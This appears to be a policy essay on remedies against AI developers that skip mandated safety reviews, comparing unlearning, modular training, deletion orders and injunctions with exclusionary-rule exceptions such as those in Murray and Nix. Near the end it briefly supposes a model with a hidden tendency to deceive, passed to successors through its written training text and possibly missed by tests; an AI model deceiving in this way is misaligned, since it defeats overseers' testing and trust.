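In several of these examples, the fairest remedy is to remove one ability and leave the rest of the model alone. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of removing the effects of particular training data. The surest is to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. This is very expensive, and the new model will behave differently from the old one, so even a prompt replacement can disrupt customers whose software relies on the old model.

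Retraining a model without certain documents may not remove the ability they helped to teach. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image generator retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman. The new model may still be able to draw something very like him, because it generalizes from other material. Likewise, a developer can leave out a particular paper on designing viruses, but the general knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule is not a separate item in the data that it can delete.

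A court can give a developer a precise order to retrain a model without certain documents. If it orders the developer to remove an ability, it also has to specify a test and a maximum score for the model.

Retraining costs less if the developer has kept different kinds of data apart. Achille and colleagues describe systems that divide the training data into portions and train a small separate model on each, so the developer can discard or retrain only the models trained on the unwanted data. In one set of image-recognition experiments, removal cost as little as 0.3% as much as full retraining, but the combined system made more errors. If the unwanted data is spread across every portion, the developer has to retrain all the models.

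More recent designs keep a single model but reserve part of it for a sensitive subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on English Wikipedia so that articles they had identified as biology changed only the reserved part. They then set the weights in that part to zero. Relearning the lost biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. Their design slowed the training of everything else by about 6%.

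In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In models of up to five billion weights, switching off a module worked about as well as never training on that subject. The design also worked better than ordinary filtering when half of the training data had no labels. The filtered models performed on the excluded subjects as if they had received 85% of the normal training, compared with 60% for the models with modules.

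These designs would make capability rollback much more practical, but the developer has to choose them before training. A developer rushed enough to skip a review may not bother, so lawmakers would probably have to require it. Roland and colleagues also warn that some abilities overlap too much to separate, and the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons. They have not tested their method on models as large as the leading ones.

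The modules are designed to let a company offer sensitive abilities only to trusted customers, and turning a module back on fully restores the ability. A court would therefore have to order the developer to destroy the module rather than just switch it off.

### How long unlearning lasts

A developer that planned nothing in advance can still try unlearning, which changes the weights of a finished model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed unlearning among the field's unsolved problems, and newer methods work better but still aren't permanent. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that contribute most to a dangerous ability and changed mainly those. This reduced an eight-billion-weight model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from 62% to 39%, while keeping about 96% of its general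 performance. The 39% is still well above the 25% the model would get by guessing among four answers, and enough further training partly restored the ability.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much further training it takes to undo different kinds of removal. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models of about a billion weights on roughly 20 billion tokens each. They then trained each model on medical articles until it predicted medical text as well as a model with nothing removed.

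| How they limited medical knowledge | Medical text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Filtering out medical documents before training | 0.10 million tokens |
| The same filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering out individual medical terms | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering out documents, and suppressing medical knowledge throughout training | 2.09 million tokens |

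The last method regularly interrupted normal training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The effect lasted 20 times as long as with filtering alone. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the original training text. Predicting articles is also an imperfect measure of medical knowledge. After much longer retraining, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model trained on filtered documents.

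Researchers disagree about how much protection filtering gives. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of retraining, more than ten times as much as models with the best protections added after training. The paper acknowledges that this is not much in absolute terms, but argues that collecting good enough data to retrain a model could cost tens of thousands of dollars. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found that filtering lasts longer than unlearning, up to 13 times as long in its largest models.

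*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the earlier result, arguing that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came from how the model's weights happened to represent what it had learned. It shows that an unfiltered model can gain similar resistance with little effort if someone rewrites its weights in another form. If this is right, a model that is slow to relearn a subject may still have the knowledge, so a regulator could not rely on slow relearning as proof of removal.

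Most of this research is about outsiders who download a model and try to restore what its developer removed. A developer under a court order could do this much more easily, because it has the original training data and may have a backup of the original weights. Unlearning can therefore satisfy an order only if the developer intends to obey it.

Even an obedient developer may restore a removed ability by accident. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of some fictitious authors. They then trained it on questions with the same wording about other authors, and the forgotten names came back. Training on differently worded questions about the forgotten authors had much less effect. Rephrasing the material in many ways before the unlearning prevented most of this relearning. Companies adjust their models constantly, so a regulator that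 found a forbidden ability in a new version would struggle to show that the developer had restored it on purpose.

The regulator would also have to inspect each new version of the model for as long as the order lasted. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) points out that a single check cannot show that nobody added the data back later.

### Copies, successors and what engineers remember

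Deleting the whole model avoids the difficulty of isolating one ability, but for the deletion to work, the developer must destroy every copy. Copies may be in the developer's backups, with its cloud providers, and with customers who run the model on their own machines. An order can cover these copies if the developer has kept track of them.

A deletion order comes too late if the developer has already published the weights, since anyone may have saved a copy. A developer that has skipped a test could therefore protect itself by releasing the weights and then arguing that deleting its own copy would achieve nothing. Releasing them would lose it some revenue, but a law that relied on deletion would still need a separate and heavier penalty for publishing an untested model.

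The deleted model may also have helped to train others. A developer can distil it into a smaller model, or use it to write examples and grade answers for its successor. An order could adapt the FTC's wording to cover models developed even partly from an untested one. But a leading laboratory may use such a model for so much of its work that it influences almost every later project, and a court would have to decide which of them the order covers.

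Achille and colleagues suggest a version of this as a legitimate technique. A developer trains a model on protected pictures, uses it to generate new pictures that differ from them as much as possible, and trains a second model only on the new ones. When they tried this in 2023, the second model identified flowers with 52% accuracy, compared with 96% after training on the real pictures. Developers of language models now routinely train on text that other models have written, so a developer that had to delete a language model could probably preserve much more of its value than this by keeping text the model had written.

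A deletion order can't make engineers forget what they learned. Suppose a team spent nine months finding a good design and mixture of data, then three months on the final training run. After deletion, it only has to repeat the training run. If the breach was skipping a six-week test, the developer loses more time than it gained. But if it saved six months by ignoring a review, it is three months ahead even after retraining.

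A court can forbid the developer to release any comparable model for a fixed period, whether it kept the old one or trained another. The developer's staff would keep their knowledge but could not use it to reach the market first. The injunction in the 1990 trade-secrets case that Utsunomiya and colleagues cite had a similar purpose. When a breach mainly saves the developer time, such a ban matches the gain more closely than deletion does, without destroying anything.

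### How soon the ability is available elsewhere

A capability that one developer loses may soon be available from another. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how long the best open-weight models take to match closed models, whose weights companies keep private. He compared each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

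Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so Raschka's figure may understate how far behind the open-weight models are. He also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

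If three months is roughly right, a six-week test is very costly for a leading developer. Suppose an open-weight model will match the developer's new model in early June, whatever the developer does. If the developer releases the new model on March 1 without the test, it has about 93 days in which nobody can get the same ability for free. If it runs the test first, it has about 51. Skipping the test nearly doubles the most profitable part of the model's life.

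Because of the same short lead, a deletion order quickly becomes less effective. An order in April would remove most of the developer's advantage. If the order came in December, the developer could download a free model at least as good as the deleted one and adapt it for its customers, for far less than the cost of a new training run. Even a late order might hurt a company with little else to sell, because its customers could switch to the free model themselves and never return.

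But officials are likely to find a late order easier to make. In April, customers who depend on the model have no equal substitute, so a judge who weighs their hardship will hesitate. By December they can switch, but the developer would lose much less from the order. A temporary suspension in April would be easier to justify than deletion, because the customers would get the model back if it passed the test.

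Deleting a dangerous model protects the public only until another developer publishes an equally dangerous one. If that will happen within a few months, deletion mainly gives people time to prepare. But Raschka's index measures general ability, and a model can match another's overall score without knowing as much about viruses, especially if its developer filtered that subject out of the training data. Removing a specific dangerous ability could therefore protect people for much longer than three months.

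An investigation as slow as the one into OkCupid would come far too late to deter the developer or protect the public, and the regulator would do better to take the profits.

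## How "we would have got it anyway" lets a wrongdoer keep the gain

A developer facing a deletion order can answer that rivals will soon have an equally good model, or that it could lawfully build the same one again. Prosecutors have made similar arguments about evidence for a century, and American courts have accepted some of them, creating four exceptions to the exclusionary rule. Independent source, inevitable discovery and attenuation concern the link between the illegal act and the evidence, while the good-faith exception concerns how far the police were to blame. All four reduce what an officer can expect to lose by breaking the rules, so their effect on deterrence depends on how easy each test is to meet.

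### Two visits to a warehouse

The independent source exception comes from *Silverthorne*, the 1920 case in which the Supreme Court stopped the government from using what it had learned from illegally seized papers. Justice Holmes added that the facts in such papers do not become "sacred and inaccessible". If the government also learns them from a source independent of the seizure, it can prove them like any other facts. For example, if officers illegally read a smuggler's ledger and a bookkeeper who knows nothing about the search later hands them a copy, they can use the copy.

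In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the Court extended the exception to officers who find the same evidence twice. Federal agents had watched two vehicles leave a warehouse in South Boston, and both turned out to contain marijuana. Agents then forced open the warehouse door with a tire iron, without a warrant, saw bales wrapped in burlap, and left. They applied for a warrant without mentioning this entry. About eight hours after the break-in, they returned with the warrant and seized 270 bales.

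The justices held, by four votes to three, that the prosecution could use the bales if the second search was "genuinely independent" of the first. Under Justice Scalia's test, the second search was not independent if what the agents saw during the first had prompted them to seek the warrant, or if they had told the magistrate about it and influenced his decision. The trial judge had never found that the agents would have sought a warrant anyway, so the Court sent the case back for a ruling on that.

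Justice Marshall, dissenting, feared that officers would now search first and get a warrant only if they found evidence. An officer with good grounds for a warrant can save himself the trouble of applying if he looks inside first and finds nothing. If he finds drugs, he can apply and say he had always meant to. The defendant can hardly disprove this, because the only direct evidence of what officers intended is their own testimony. In *Murray* the agents had not started an application before they broke in, and according to one supervisor they had not even discussed it.

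Scalia replied that an officer with good grounds for a warrant "would be foolish" to go in before getting one. He would risk losing all the evidence in the building, and he would have to convince a trial judge that the illegal entry had affected neither his decision to seek a warrant nor the magistrate's decision to grant it. An officer without good grounds would gain nothing, since he could not use what he saw to obtain the warrant. Scalia added that, according to the trial judge, these agents had gone in to catch anyone inside and protect the evidence.

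Scalia's reply depends on trial judges being hard to convince, but the New York "dropsy" cases suggest that officers can often get judges to accept a convenient story. His reply also doesn't account for illegal searches that find nothing, which never reach a judge. Marshall's argument about incentives is therefore stronger. He wanted courts to rely on facts they could check, such as whether officers had begun a warrant application before the break-in.

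### The search for Pamela Powers

Inevitable discovery goes further, because it doesn't require anyone to have actually found the evidence lawfully. The leading case is *Nix v. Williams* (1984), which FindLaw reproduces. Ten-year-old Pamela Powers disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa, on Christmas Eve 1968. The suspect, Williams, surrendered in Davenport, 160 miles away, and the police promised his lawyer that they would not question him on the drive back. On the way, a detective urged Williams to help the girl's parents give her "a Christian burial", and he led the officers to her body. The Supreme Court had already ruled that the detective's appeal violated Williams's right to a lawyer.

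Two hundred volunteers had been searching the countryside that day. When they stopped because Williams had begun to cooperate, one team was two and a half miles from the body. The organiser testified that he would have continued into the next county and had a map of it ready. The volunteers had orders to check culverts, and the body lay beside one. They would have needed another three to five hours to reach it. Williams objected that the plan to continue was an after-the-fact rationalisation, but every court that examined the evidence accepted the organiser's account.

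The prosecution has to prove "by a preponderance of the evidence" (as reprinted in the Taiwan Judicial Yuan's selection of American judgments) that lawful discovery was more likely than not. Chief Justice Burger refused to require proof of good faith too, because the police should end up in the same position as if they had obeyed the law, not a worse one. He thought this would not tempt officers to break the law, since an officer in the detective's position can rarely work out whether others will find the evidence anyway.

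That seems right about a detective in a car with a murder suspect, but officers can predict a routine. *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule*, from the UNC School of Government, summarises a North Carolina case in which officers illegally searched a home and found a pawn receipt, which led them to a shop's records of a pistol purchase. The judge admitted the records because officers in firearms cases routinely check official databases and would have found the shop that way. An officer who knows the routine can expect to keep such evidence even if he skips the lawful steps.

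### A traffic warrant

Attenuation applies when the illegal act did lead to the evidence, but only through a long or interrupted chain of events. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), federal agents arrested a man without sufficient grounds and then released him. He returned voluntarily several days later and made a statement, which the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution to use. In *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), a man confessed within two hours of an illegal arrest, and the Court excluded his confession even though the police had warned him of his right to silence. Since *Brown*, according to BHW Law Firm, courts have weighed how much time passed, whether anything intervened, and how flagrant the misconduct was.

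The Court applied these factors generously in *Utah v. Strieff* (2016). A detective who was watching a suspected drug house stopped Edward Strieff as he left it, without enough evidence to justify the stop. A records check turned up an old warrant for a traffic violation, so the detective arrested Strieff, searched him and found methamphetamine. Very little time had passed between the stop and the search, but the justices voted five to three to admit the drugs (SCOTUSblog). Justice Thomas reasoned that the warrant predated the stop and obliged the detective to make the arrest. He also thought the detective had been "at most negligent".

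Justice Sotomayor answered in dissent that the warrant was hardly a surprise. Utah's database listed more than 180,000 warrants for minor offences. Ferguson, Missouri, a town of 21,000, had warrants out for 16,000 people. Police in Newark, New Jersey, stopped 52,235 pedestrians over four years and ran warrant checks on 39,308 of them. The Justice Department thought that about 93% of the stops with warrant checks lacked proper grounds. If officers can count on finding warrants, the exception gives them a reason to make illegal stops.

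The majority thought such dragnets unlikely because, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary, they would expose the police to lawsuits and courts could treat them as flagrant misconduct. The threat of lawsuits is less reassuring given Schwartz's finding that officers almost never pay. A defendant who knows about only one stop would also struggle to prove that it was part of a pattern.

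### Relying on a mistaken authority

The good-faith exception began with *United States v. Leon* (1984). Officers had searched several homes and cars under a warrant that a judge should not have issued, because their application did not show sufficient grounds. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence because the officers had reasonably relied on the warrant. It later extended the exception to officers who relied on a statute that a court then struck down, a court clerk's outdated record, or a precedent that the Court then overruled. In *Herring*, the Alabama case about the recalled warrant, the Court limited exclusion to "deliberate, reckless, or grossly negligent conduct" and, in some circumstances, repeated carelessness. The Court reasoned that a penalty cannot usefully deter an officer who is following the law as it stands at the time.

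Tokson and Gentithes (2025) dispute this reasoning in *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception* and count how often courts use the exception. They gathered 5,531 cases from July 2015, July 2018 and July 2021, and found 1,161 in which a court addressed a request to exclude evidence under the Fourth Amendment.

| Courts | Cases on excluding evidence | Cases applying the good-faith exception | Share |
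|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 567 | 123 | 21.7% |
| State | 594 | 24 | 4.0% |
| All | 1,161 | 147 | 12.7% |

Courts applied the exception in more than one case in eight. In 30% of the cases where they applied it, they never decided whether the search was legal, so the next officer can rely on the same uncertainty. The figures omit defendants who did not challenge a search because they expected to lose under the exception.

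Tokson and Gentithes argue that the good-faith exception rewards police who rush to use new surveillance technology. Before 2018, police often obtained records of where a suspect's phone had been without a warrant. Many relied on a 1986 statute that Congress wrote with early email in mind and that did not mention phone location. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant for these records. Of 399 later decisions that applied *Carpenter* in substance, courts resolved 155 (39%) under the good-faith exception. A department that finds an old statute to cover a new technique can therefore use the technique as much as possible until a court forbids it, and keep the evidence afterwards.

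A more recent case shows how long this can last. In 2019, police investigating a robbery in Virginia got a warrant for Google's location data on phones near the scene. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the trial court thought the warrant probably violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the law was unsettled. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that obtaining the data was a search. The Court left open whether the warrant was valid and whether the exception applied, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Justice Alito wrote in dissent that "not one iota" of the ruling would change the outcome for the defendant.

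These cases show that police can keep what they find with a new technique, but not that the exception made them adopt it sooner. Of the 147 cases in the main study, 115 involved reliance on a warrant and only 15 involved a statute, so most have little to do with new technology. The argument about technology therefore rests mainly on the cases after *Carpenter* and on the incentive police face. That incentive is a persuasive reason, since a department that waits for a ruling gives up evidence it could have kept.

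### One training run, four defences

A developer can make its own version of each argument. Suppose a law requires outside reviewers to approve any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and a review takes three months. In January a developer starts a six-month run without seeking approval. For the first two months the model hardly improves at mathematics, until the engineers discover that they have to change the order of the training data. They release the model, called A, in July. In September a university publishes a similar discovery, which it has tested only on small models.

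The developer uses A to write training text for a second model, B, and uses B to write text for a third, C. All the other training data is lawful. The following June, just after the developer releases C, a regulator finds out about the missing review and orders the developer to delete A and everything derived from it.

The developer first offers a clean retraining run. It will delete all three models, get approval, and train a replacement without using any of their weights or outputs. Because the engineers now know the right order for the data, the run will take four months instead of six. A regulator who inspected the replacement's data and weights would find nothing wrong. But under the test in *Murray*, the developer would have to show that A had not prompted the new run and that nothing it learned from A had influenced the plan it gave the reviewers. It can't show the second, because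 it learned the order of the data from A.

If regulators accepted the retraining run anyway, developers would have the incentive that Marshall described. Suppose one new design in three works, and a developer tries them one at a time. If it asks for approval before training, it waits through three reviews on average, or nine months, for each design that works. If it trains first and asks only about the successes, it waits three months for one review and spends four months repeating the run. It finishes two months sooner even if it always admits what it did, although it has to pay for an extra run. If it says nothing and nobody notices, it saves all nine months.

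The developer's second argument is that public research would have given it the same capability anyway. The September paper is better evidence than usually supports such claims, because the regulator can check its date. But the university had tried the method only on small models. In *Nix* the volunteers had a map, instructions and only a few miles to go. The developer would need something similarly concrete, such as a dated plan to try the method on a full-size model.

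Timing matters more here than it did in *Nix*, where the Iowa weather was below freezing, so the body would have been in much the same condition a few hours later. A model that arrives a few months later can be worth far less. If the developer had asked for a review in January, it would have started training in April, made the same false start, and released A in October, so it would still have got the model, but three months later.

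Burger's reassurance about incentives also fails for AI developers, because they can often predict what others will discover. Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one, so a leading laboratory can safely assume that somebody will soon match nearly anything it builds. If being matched soon were a complete defence, a developer could almost never lose a model for skipping a step. A court can avoid this by asking both whether and when the developer would have obtained the model lawfully.

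Next the developer argues that C is too distant from A to count as its product. Suppose A wrote a fifth of B's training text and B wrote a fifth of C's. On a crude count, A is responsible for 4% of what C learned from. That may understate A's influence, since its text could have taught B the skills that made B's output useful for training C. The *Brown* factors give no clear answer either. Eleven months passed between A's release and C's. The developer built two new models in that time, but it had always planned to replace A, so B and C were as predictable as the traffic warrants in Utah. There would be a much better reason to treat the link as broken if reviewers had approved C with full knowledge of its ancestry. Unless such approval is required, this exception would reward the developer that replaces its models fastest.

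Finally, the developer says that the rule was unclear. The law did not specify whether to count the computing used to generate training text. The run for A used 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations without that computing, just under the limit, and 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> with it, which is over the limit. The officers in *Leon* had relied on a judge, who had no stake in the case. The developer relied on its own reading of the rule, like the police who applied an email statute to phone tracking. If that reading excuses it, every developer has a reason to rush to exploit a gap in the rules before the regulator closes it.

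A regulator could accept this defence only from developers that had asked in advance whether they needed a review. A developer would keep its model if the regulator had wrongly told it in writing that it didn't need one, but not if it had guessed. The regulator would have to answer quickly. If an answer took four months and the review took three, a developer that was honestly unsure would do better to request the review.

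### Presuming that a derived model is tainted

*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a rule for models like B and C. It addresses cases where a developer trains a first model on copyrighted books without permission, filters that model's output to remove recognisable passages, and trains a second model on the rest. The second model can then help to train a third. By then a novelist can no longer find a passage that resembles her book, even if the model owes part of its skill to the book.

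Under the proposal, a court must first have ruled that training the original model infringed copyright. The novelist must then show that the later model is "principally derived" from the original. She could do this by showing that the developer started from the original model's weights, distilled it, or took a large share of the training data from its output. The court would then presume that the later model was tainted unless the developer proved otherwise.

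Mukherjee and Chang want the developer to carry the burden of persuasion, which means it must convince the court that its account is more likely than not true. Under a lighter burden, the developer would only have to produce some evidence, and the novelist would then have to disprove records that she had no part in making. American patent law already shifts the heavier burden to the manufacturer in some disputes over secret manufacturing processes. Once the patent owner has made a threshold showing, the manufacturer must prove that it used a different process, since only it knows what happens in its factory. Similarly, under the exclusionary rule, the prosecution must prove that the police had, or would have had, a lawful route to the evidence.

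The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that the model has an independent lineage. It would need a tamper-evident list of every dataset, the dataset licences, and a chart showing which saved version of a model each later version came from. It could instead show that it had removed the taint, either by retraining from scratch on lawful data or by unlearning verified by independent auditors. Filtering the output would not be enough. Because the records contain trade secrets, only the novelist's outside lawyers and experts would see them. If the records did not settle the matter, the court could appoint a neutral expert to test the model.

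If the developer failed, the court would choose a remedy in proportion to the harm. It could order the developer to disable the affected part of the model, pay a continuing royalty, or stop using the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. Mukherjee and Chang would reserve destruction for exceptional cases, such as wilful and continued infringement.

The proposal compares its two rebuttals to independent source and attenuation, and offers none based on inevitable discovery. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that public research would have led it to the same model. Unclear rules would matter mainly when the court chose the remedy, since it could treat innocent infringers more leniently. The proposal is therefore stricter than the exceptions available to police, although much depends on how courts interpret "principally derived".

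One objection is that a start-up that bought machine-written training text in good faith would face the same presumption as a developer that set out to hide its piracy. The legal scholar Mark Lemley has suggested that courts consider the wrongdoer's state of mind, the chance of detecting the infringement, and how much the later product added of its own. Mukherjee and Chang reply that nobody could assess these for every generation of a model. Large companies could also afford the record-keeping more easily than small ones. Mukherjee and Chang expect certified clean datasets to reduce the cost, but somebody would have to create and check them first.

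Lawsuits are also slow, so a developer may have retired the original model long before a court rules on it. This makes it more important for the presumption to apply to the model's successors, which may be the only ones in use by then.

### Clean data and a missing review

The proposal would not apply to the developer in the example, because its data was lawful and no court could rule that it had infringed copyright. A regulator who asked for the same records would find nothing wrong with them. Unlearning would be useless too, because A contains nothing the developer has to remove.

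The burden of proof is easier to adapt. If a developer's log contained no approval for a model or one of its ancestors, the regulator would presume that the developer had gained from the breach, and the developer would have to prove how small the gain was. In the example, the developer would need dated plans and budgets to show that it could lawfully have released A in October. The regulator could apply this presumption without waiting years for a copyright judgment.

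It is less obvious that the taint should pass from one model to the next. Unlawful data can influence a successor through the text the first model writes, but failing to test the first model adds nothing to it that a successor could inherit. If C passes a thorough test of its own, the regulator may know all it needs to about C. But A could have a hidden fault, such as a tendency to deceive, that passes to C through the text A wrote for its training and that a test of C might miss, so reviewers would want to examine A as well. Deleting A immediately would destroy the evidence, so the regulator should first have the developer seal it and hand over access.

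The head start does pass to A's successors, B and C, because the developer could begin work on them earlier than it lawfully could have. Once it was selling C, the developer would lose nothing from a ban on A alone.

### Separate teams and lost time

Software companies use clean-room development to show that they did not copy a rival's program. One team studies the program and describes what it does, and a second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the description. Mukherjee and Chang treat a model with an independent lineage as the equivalent, and cite *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) as approving clean-room development. In both cases, however, the court excused copying that programmers had done while developing a compatible product, so neither shows that separating the teams is always enough.

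A developer could rebuild a model this way after an unlawful run. The second team would have no access to A, its outputs, the training logs or the engineers who ran it. It would work from published research and a plan that reviewers had approved. Marshall said the clearest case for the independent source exception was a separate line of investigation shielded from what the illegal search had revealed. A regulator can check who opened which files more easily than it can find out what an engineer remembers.

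However, the managers who pay for the second team know that A worked. If they tell the team to spend $80 million on the same design, the team can guess that it worked. An outside reviewer could prevent this by choosing among several designs without knowing which one had succeeded. The team would also have to avoid using A or its successors as coding assistants, since their output could reveal what the first team had learned. A small laboratory might not have enough engineers for two separate teams, and in that case would have to hire outsiders.

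Trade-secret law has a simpler remedy. Mukherjee and Chang cite *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining* (1965), in which an appeals court upheld an injunction that lasted only as long as the defendant would have needed to develop the product independently. The court had to decide only how long independent development would have taken, not whether it would have happened.

In the example, the developer released A three months early, so the matching injunction would stop it from offering A, B, C or any comparable model for three months. Deletion would keep the developer off the market for longer. The original engineers would need seven months to build a replacement, including the review, and a separate team that started from the university's paper might need eight. In both cases the developer would also have to pay for another training run.

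A three-month ban, though, only puts the developer back where it would have been without the breach, as Burger's principle does for the police. Because regulators miss some breaches, the ban would have to be longer or come with a fine. If they catch one in three, a ban alone would have to last nine months. That is longer than either rebuild would take, but it would not waste the money the developer had spent on training.

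A clean-room rebuild makes more sense when the developer used unlawful data, because the new model then has to be free of what the old one learned from that data. When the developer skipped a review, an injunction is simpler, because nobody has to trace A's influence on C. A court would still have to estimate how long lawful development would have taken. It could look at how long rivals needed, and assume the longest plausible time unless the developer proved it would have been quicker.

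### Leaving room for honest development

A rule with no exceptions would be hard to defend, even though every exception helps some wrongdoers. One illegal look into a warehouse would make the drugs there permanently unusable as evidence, even if officers who knew nothing about it later found them lawfully. A developer that had once trained a model without a review could never lawfully build anything similar. The ban might also extend to a company that had obeyed every rule but hired one of that developer's engineers.

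A developer also needs a lawful way to rebuild after a breach. Directors who discover that a manager skipped a review are more likely to report it if the company can accept a ban and then rebuild.

Rivals also need protection, because two laboratories that read the same papers often have the same idea. A laboratory that never had access to A has done nothing wrong if its own model turns out to be similar. Under Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, the claimant has to show derivation before the burden shifts, so resemblance alone would not be enough to shift it.

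A false account of independent work can sound the same as a true one by the time a regulator asks. Evidence from before the breach is more reliable. A developer could deposit a sealed, dated copy of its research plans with the regulator, which would cost very little and could later prove what it had intended to do. To stop developers from depositing hundreds of vague plans to cover every possibility, the regulator could give weight only to those that already had staff and a budget. The prosecution in *Nix* could likewise point to 200 people who were already out searching.
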